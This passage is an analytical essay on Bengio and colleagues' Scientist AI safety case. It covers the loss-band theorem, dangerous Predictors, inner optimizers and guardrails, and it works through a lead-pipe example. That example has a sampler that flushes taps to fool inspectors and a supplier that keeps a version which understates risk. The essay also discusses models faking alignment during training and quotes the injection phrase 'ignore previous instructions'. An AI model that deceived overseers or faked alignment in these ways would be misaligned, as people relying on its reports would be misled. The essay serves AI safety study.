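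The idea that training works roughly like this is called the *volume hypothesis*. It holds that simple functions take up more of the space of possible parameters, and that training is more likely to find low-loss functions that take up more of this space. Scherlis and Belrose cite earlier experiments on very simple tasks, in which guessing parameters at random until the loss was low produced networks that generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. They think the strongest version, in which training samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior over parameters, is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent settles much faster in some directions than in others. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which volume determines which low-loss region training reaches but not where it ends up within that region.

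In one experiment, the researchers built something like a dangerous Predictor by training an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to do well on its training images and badly on a separate "poison" set. The finished network occupied less volume than one trained normally, which suggests that networks with this kind of selective failure are rarer. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 training steps.

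This is mildly encouraging for the claim that R_shell is small. However, the poisoned network's mistakes were not part of a plan, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also interpret a smaller volume as a sign of more complicated behaviour, but a network whose mistakes all came from a simple inner goal might not be complicated, so networks like it might not be rare.

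The theorem does not seem to apply to LawZero's short-term plan. If fine-tuning always starts from one existing model, that model is the only network initialization can produce. The first update then produces a network that initialization could not have produced, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Errors that the loss barely penalizes

The appendix also gives a geometric reason to expect dangerous Predictors to be rare. Suppose a Predictor answers 10,000 questions, ten of which control a particular harm, and is dangerous if those ten account for at least 1% of its total squared error. Suppose also that its loss fixes this total but not how it is divided among the questions. If every division is equally likely, the ten critical questions account for 0.1% of the total on average.

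The formula in the 2026 paper gives a chance of less than one in 10³⁰ for this, but it reverses the two arguments of a KL divergence. The exact chance is about 4 in 10¹⁷, which is still tiny and would shrink quickly if the number of questions and the number of critical ones grew together.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all divisions are equally likely. If the loss counted errors on the critical questions only a hundredth as heavily, those errors would typically be ten times as large. The ten questions would then account for about 9% of the total, and a typical Predictor in the band would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the loss barely penalizes harmful errors.

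The design partly addresses this by requiring training to give at least a set minimum of its weight to questions about the specified harm, so that mistakes on them raise the loss. This protects against harms the designers have described, provided the minimum is high enough for the questions that matter.

### How much the theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once one grants that C_bad exists. A finite C_bad is easy to find. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start, training can multiply that share by at most a billion, because no share can exceed 100%. Setting C_bad to a billion therefore satisfies the theorem, but the resulting limit on the dangerous share is 100%. The safety claim depends on C_bad being small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither constant can be computed directly in practice.

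The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. An inner optimizer would have to keep its loss low and its explanations coherent while making organized mistakes about harm. The training objective penalizes such mistakes, and should do so whether they come from a hidden goal, ordinary inaccuracy or too much belief in a theory about a malicious agent. Gradient descent could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that affects training, such as unusually large gradients.

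Training without a world-dependent reward removes the most obvious cause of a large C_bad, but the argument does not rule out less obvious causes. Consequence-invariant training treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike, but a network can have a simple internal structure that makes it easy to learn and also gives it a goal. Hubinger and colleagues' reasons for expecting search concern this kind of accident.

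### The fallback result and a way to test the bound

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that needs neither R_shell nor C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and its Guardrail should approach the ideal Guardrail based on that posterior. If the ideal Guardrail keeps the total risk below the threshold, the trained system will too, in the limit.

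An inner optimizer would not be a problem in a network with exactly zero loss. The network might still run a search, but all its answers would match the posterior, so a hidden goal could not change any of them.

Real training stops before the Predictor fully converges to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that it converges on a typical query, which allows large errors on a small and shrinking fraction of queries. If critical questions made up one query in a million, a Predictor could get every one of them wrong and still match the posterior on 99.9999% of queries. An inner optimizer that waited for a rare opportunity would make errors of this kind. Giving questions about harm extra weight during training would help only if those questions resembled the ones that arise in use.

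Bengio and colleagues also propose trying to disprove their claim by training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them into bands by loss and searching each band for dangerous ones. The search would focus on the bands where training usually ends. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small. A related test would check whether researchers can identify the dangerous Predictors in a band from gradients or other quantities that affect training. If they can, training might favour those Predictors by accident.

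Passing these tests would prove much less. If researchers drew a million Predictors at random from a band and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident that the dangerous share was below about three in a million, which is still far above 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues accept that such experiments cannot certify the bound without a supporting argument about the networks' structure.

### Evidence from language models

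Language models offer indirect evidence, because pretraining, the first stage of their training, only rewards them for predicting text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what this text contained about AI affected the models' scores on alignment tests. Pretraining designed to improve alignment raised the scores of base models, which had only been pretrained. It also substantially reduced misalignment after *post-training*, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

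Prediction-only training can therefore give a model good or bad tendencies. Imitation of what people write about AI is enough to explain these tendencies, even if the model does no internal search, and test scores can't show whether it does. These results support the concern about imitation more than the concern about inner optimizers. They are also a reason to record human writing as claims by particular sources, as the 2026 design does.

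*Alignment Pretraining* links goals in a stricter sense to post-training. Early in post-training, a model might pick up an unintended goal, recognize that it is being trained, and pretend to be aligned to keep later training from removing the goal. The paper suggests that a base model with better tendencies may be less likely to do this, but leaves the question to future work. LawZero also points to post-training, arguing that training assistants to please people makes them "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

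Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. Modern assistants learn from both human text and rewards, so these results do not show which kind of training is responsible.

The silent-teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues makes a cleaner comparison because it tests the same language model before and after training for a reward. Only the trained version learned to say nothing. But saying nothing requires no search, so the result is evidence about the behavior that reward training produces, not about whether the network contains an inner optimizer.

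None of these models had the Predictor's training objective or its separation of claims from facts. A more direct experiment would start two networks from the same random parameters and give them the same records. Researchers would train one to match the posterior and reward the other for what happened after people read its answers. They could then ask both about situations in which a false answer would bring about the rewarded outcome. If only the second network gave the false answers, the result would support the claim that goals come from the reward. If both did, removing the world-dependent reward would not have been enough to prevent them.

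## Which ingredient guards against which failure

Nobody has run that comparison of two networks, but thought experiments can show what each of the safety case's three ingredients contributes. *Sampling* is meant to cover all the plausible theories instead of only the best one. The *epistemic target* means that the system is trained to estimate whether a statement is true, rather than what people say or want to hear. The *absence of goals* means that the system has no preference about what happens after people read its answers.

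Suppose a city's water utility wants to switch to a cheaper disinfectant. Many of the old pipes contain lead, and a mineral crust inside them keeps the lead out of the water. The utility asks an AI system for advice.

### Keeping only the best theory

The utility's records fit two theories. The first, with 60% of the posterior weight, is that the crust will hold, under which the chance of lead in the water is 0.5%. The second, with 40%, is that the new disinfectant will dissolve the crust, under which the chance is 50%. The weighted average is about 20%. A system that uses only the more probable theory answers 0.5%, so the utility switches to the new disinfectant.

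This system is overconfident, but it has nothing to gain from the switch. In another case, the same overconfidence could make it oppose a harmless change. The mistake can still do a lot of damage, because every city with similar pipes gets the same answer. If 50 cities switch and the less likely theory is true, about 25 of them will have lead in their water. The 2026 safety argument sets aside honest mistakes that are not coordinated, but these mistakes are coordinated because they all come from the same wrong theory.

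The argument about goals still holds. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The same proof works for this system because using one theory alone is mathematically the same as adding "this theory is true" to the data, and theories are among the things that must stay the same under any shuffle of the future.

The system lacks *epistemic caution*, which the paper defines with a tolerance, ρ. A Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ. With ρ at 10%, the answer of 0.5% is a failure, because it is below 5% while the posterior is about 20%. The bounds for the Bayesian oracle guardrail no longer apply, because they depend on checking less likely theories for harm. The fallback result doesn't apply either, because more computing power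 would only bring this system closer to the wrong answer.

### Sampling plans that succeed

Suppose the system samples plans instead of theories, and the reward is the chance of passing the next lead inspection. Replacing the pipes has a 30% chance, because the work may not finish in time. Adding a chemical that slows corrosion has a 60% chance. Running the taps for several minutes before the inspectors arrive has a 90% chance, because it flushes out the water standing in the pipes.

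A maximizer would always choose to deceive the inspectors, while a proportional sampler would do so half the time (0.9 ÷ 1.8). This advantage shrinks as the number of harmful plans grows. If the system can write nine versions of the flushing plan that differ only in which taps to run, those versions make up 90% of the draws.

In the 2024 post, Bengio proposed a system with a similar planning step. It uses the same posterior over theories to obtain actions and to veto them. The system draws an action on the assumption that it led to the desired outcome, then rejects it if a plausible theory predicts serious harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of drawing an action is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of success.

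The argument for the guardrail still holds after this change, because the oracle bounds apply to any proposed action, however it was produced. A guardrail with a good posterior would predict that flushing the taps leaves people drinking lead. But Bengio points out that if the shared network lacks a theory, both the proposals and the check will lack it too.

A limit like the quantilizer's also holds, but it doesn't help much here because the deceptive plan was common to begin with. If the three original plans start out equally likely, sampling raises the deceptive plan's share from a third to a half, a factor of only 1.5.

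The argument about goals fails because changing the target from truth to success gives the system a goal. Sampling only makes the system pursue that goal less consistently. The 2026 ban on rewarding consequences would exclude this sampler even if every score came from a simulation, because the ban covers predicted consequences as well as actual ones.

### Choosing versions by their results

In the last case, the utility's supplier trains 100 versions of a Predictor to match the posterior. All have about the same loss, but each has small errors of its own. The supplier lets each version advise one city for a year and keeps the one whose city records the fewest cases of lead poisoning.

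Two of the versions tend to understate the risk. People who read those versions' answers worry less and get fewer blood tests, so their cities record about 20 cases each instead of 40, even though just as many people are ill. If chance typically moves each count up or down by five, the lowest count among the other 98 cities will be around 28, so the supplier will almost certainly keep one of the two misleading versions.

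One round of selection has raised the chance of ending up with a misleading version from 2% to nearly 100%, even though nobody rewarded deception and the training objective still looks honest. C_bad in the loss-band theorem is now close to 50. The theorem remains true, but the reason for expecting C_bad to be small no longer applies. Better sampling would not restore it, because even if every version covered both theories about the crust, the supplier would still favour the errors that hide illness.

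The fallback result still holds. With enough computing power, all 100 versions would give the same answers, so it would not matter which one the supplier selected.

The supplier's good intentions do not exempt it from the ban, because Bengio and colleagues exclude rewards for any downstream outcome, including the avoidance of harm. The supplier could instead compare the versions on a fixed set of past records. Bengio and colleagues also state in the paper's introduction that the results of deployment must not shape the selection of future Predictors. This rule is demanding for a business, since a company would arguably break it by dropping one version because its customers preferred another's forecasts.

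### Six failures and their safeguards

The table lists the main safeguard against each of six failures and where each paper describes it. The papers do not sort their arguments into these three ingredients, so the second column is an interpretation.

| Failure | Ingredient | Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident harm estimate | Sampling in 2025, epistemic target in 2026 | Average over all plausible explanations (section 3.3.4) | Approach the posterior, so that false confidence becomes rare (Proposition 4.14) |
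| Ambiguous instruction | Sampling in 2025, epistemic target in 2026 | Estimate the risk across all plausible readings (section 3.3.4) | Represent ambiguity as uncertainty in the answer (Definition 4.5) |
| Malign theory | Epistemic target | A prior and data that penalize hidden agents (section 3.7.6) | A neutral prior and explanations people can inspect (appendix C.3) |
| Inner optimizer | Absence of goals | A training objective isolated from the world (section 3.7.2) | No training signal for the coordinated errors it would need (section 2.4) |
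| Self-fulfilling prediction | Absence of goals | Questions about a world in which the answer has no effect (section 3.7.4) | Publication as an intervention, with audited rules for choosing a forecast (section 2.4) |
| Agent built by a user | None of the three | Guardrails, laws and treaties (section 3.1.5) | Outside the paper's scope (section 1.2) |

For ambiguous instructions, the 2026 paper requires *semantic coverage*, meaning the Predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data rule it out. "Keep the water safe" might mean safe on average or safe at every tap. If both readings are plausible, a plan that poisons a few households should raise the estimated risk even if the water is safe on average.

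Covering several readings may not be enough if something is searching for a loophole. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that withstood optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They consider an imperfect definition sufficient because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable for a Predictor with no goals, but a guardrail that checks a strong agent would face that pressure. As a partial defence, the 2025 paper suggests refusing questions with extremely improbable premises, which a capable system with conflicting instructions might use to get around a safety rule.

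Sampling does not keep malign theories out, so the designers rely on the prior and the data to keep their weight small.

The 2024 post gives another reason to expect ordinary human theories to do well under such a prior. A published theory can have a very short description because the system can cite it. Picking one document out of 100 million takes only about 27 bits, while a new theory needs a full description. This would help honest theories, though a malign one could build on the same published work.

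None of the three ingredients prevents a user from building an agent, and accuracy may make it easier. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a good Predictor retains the information needed to predict the next word of a text. Someone could ask the Predictor how probable each possible continuation is and use the answers to run an ordinary language model, which a simple program can turn into an agent.

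The epistemic target partly protects against hostile text. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the design records only that somebody wrote them, so the Predictor should not follow them. The target does not protect against a user who controls the surrounding code.

The 2026 paper sets conditions for the use of tools such as databases and simulations, an ordinary step towards agency. The system may use a tool only to improve its estimate for the current question, and it may treat the results only as information. If a learned component chooses the tools, training must reward it for improving the estimate's match with the posterior, not for its effects on the world. The paper leaves to future work whether the safety properties hold when several Predictors interact.

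### The change of emphasis from 2023 to 2026

*AI Scientists* (Bengio, May 2023) divided the work between two networks. The first, the "AI Scientist", would generate theories. Bengio called it the safest kind of AI because it "has no goal and it does not plan". The second would learn from the first how to answer questions. He called it the "AI Agent" because anyone could use it to pursue a goal by asking how to reach that goal and supplying new observations.

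Sampling is secondary in the 2023 post. A large network cannot list every theory, so it represents them by learning to "sample one theory at a time". Two of the four papers in the footnotes are about GFlowNets. Covering the plausible theories becomes important only when Bengio turns to AIs that act. He thinks such an AI should avoid an action if some of those theories predict major harm.

That argument soon became the main one. In a talk that December, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) looked for safety guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors. The 2024 post is almost entirely about finding every plausible theory. It says that an AI able to keep track of them all would have "a perfectly safe way to act", and it barely mentions the absence of goals. The post's planning step, which draws actions that lead to a desired outcome, would not fit the later designs.

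The 2025 paper discusses both ideas at length. Bengio and colleagues call the Bayesian approach a core feature and suggest GFlowNets for sampling theories, approximating answers, searching for explanations and proposing experiments. But in their section on preventing hidden agency, they rely mainly on other safeguards, such as the isolated training objective, and mention keeping several hypotheses only in passing.

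The question-answering network, called the "AI Agent" in 2023 and the "inference machine" in 2025, estimates the posterior predictive in both designs, but the 2025 paper describes the whole system as non-agentic. Bengio had to argue in 2023 only that a generator of theories had no goals, while in 2025 he and his colleagues had to argue the same about a system that answers questions. This may be why the 2025 paper devotes so much more space to safeguards against hidden agency.

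*A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) argues that causing harm takes both intention and capability, and proposes removing the intention.

The 2026 paper lists four ingredients for its safety argument: the loss-band theorem, the rarity of dangerous Predictors at every level of loss, consequence-invariance with audited choices in the Scaffold, and a neutral prior and dataset. Sampling is not among them. The paper refers to GFlowNets only through the works it cites, and it uses the Explainer's samples to make the estimates more accurate.

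The shift in emphasis is an inference from what each document argues, since none of them describes one. The 2026 paper describes itself as a formal treatment of the 2025 design. It concentrates on whether training will produce a dangerous Predictor and sets requirements without choosing an algorithm, so GFlowNets would have had little place in it even if the emphasis had not changed. It still lists efficient approximation of the posterior as an open problem. Sampling has therefore become less important to the argument for safety, but may be just as important as before to building the system. The absence of goals was prominent in 2023 and nearly disappeared in 2024, so its importance has not risen steadily either.

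Bengio now often summarizes the case with the word "honesty". He told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The 2026 paper defines honesty more broadly than the ordinary sense of saying what one believes, which sounds like the epistemic target alone. Under its definition, an honest Predictor must be calibrated, fair and non-strategic, with answers that do not depend on any preference about their effects. This combines the epistemic target with the absence of goals. The supplier's 100 versions show why both are necessary. All of them were trained on an honest target, but the supplier still chose a misleading version.

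### What commentators have made of it

Outside commentators have argued mostly about goals and honesty. When Bengio and colleagues announced the 2025 paper on an online forum, one critic objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic argued that a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody acts on its ratings. The critic also expected most of the safeguards to fail against a superhuman system, and doubted that having one correct answer to each question would leave the system no choice. Several world models might fit the data, each with its own consistent answers, and the system could pick among them.

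This last objection holds against a system that keeps only its best theory. An exact posterior would leave no such choice, because it averages over all the models that fit. But if training missed some of those models, the network could still favour one set of answers, so the argument against hidden goals depends partly on how well training covers them.

A defender in the same discussion, who did not claim to speak for Bengio, replied that the danger depends on how training selects a system's outputs. At one extreme is a system that learns over several years to raise a company's share price. Current language models trained by reinforcement learning are less extreme because their tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the world. At the other extreme, training scores the outputs themselves and ignores their effects. Agents are worrying because training selects their outputs to bring about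 certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's answers should follow from a criterion such as truth, regardless of how readers respond. The defender set aside self-fulfilling predictions and conceded that extra code could turn an oracle into an agent, and that an agent might also arise by accident.

Another participant pointed out that if training without outcomes is less efficient, a developer will need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that extra power might itself produce agency. An extreme example is drawing a network's parameters at random until the loss is low. This avoids gradient descent, but the participant doubted that anyone would consider it safer. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect.

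*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short critique, argues that honest answers can be dangerous by themselves. If somebody asks how to cure cancer, a truthful answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The designers rely on the Guardrail to prevent this kind of harm, so the objection is more about how people use the system than about any goals it might have.

Another objection in the critique is that a system may not be able to learn causes without acting, since a correlation in the records may have several explanations. Bengio noted this ambiguity in 2024 and gave it as a reason to keep every causal theory that fits the records. The Scientist AI could also learn from experiments people have carried out. If the utility has no such results, the theory that the crust will dissolve retains its 40% weight, and a cautious guardrail keeps blocking the switch. In this case, the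 inability to act makes the system less useful but not less safe, provided the sampler has found both theories.
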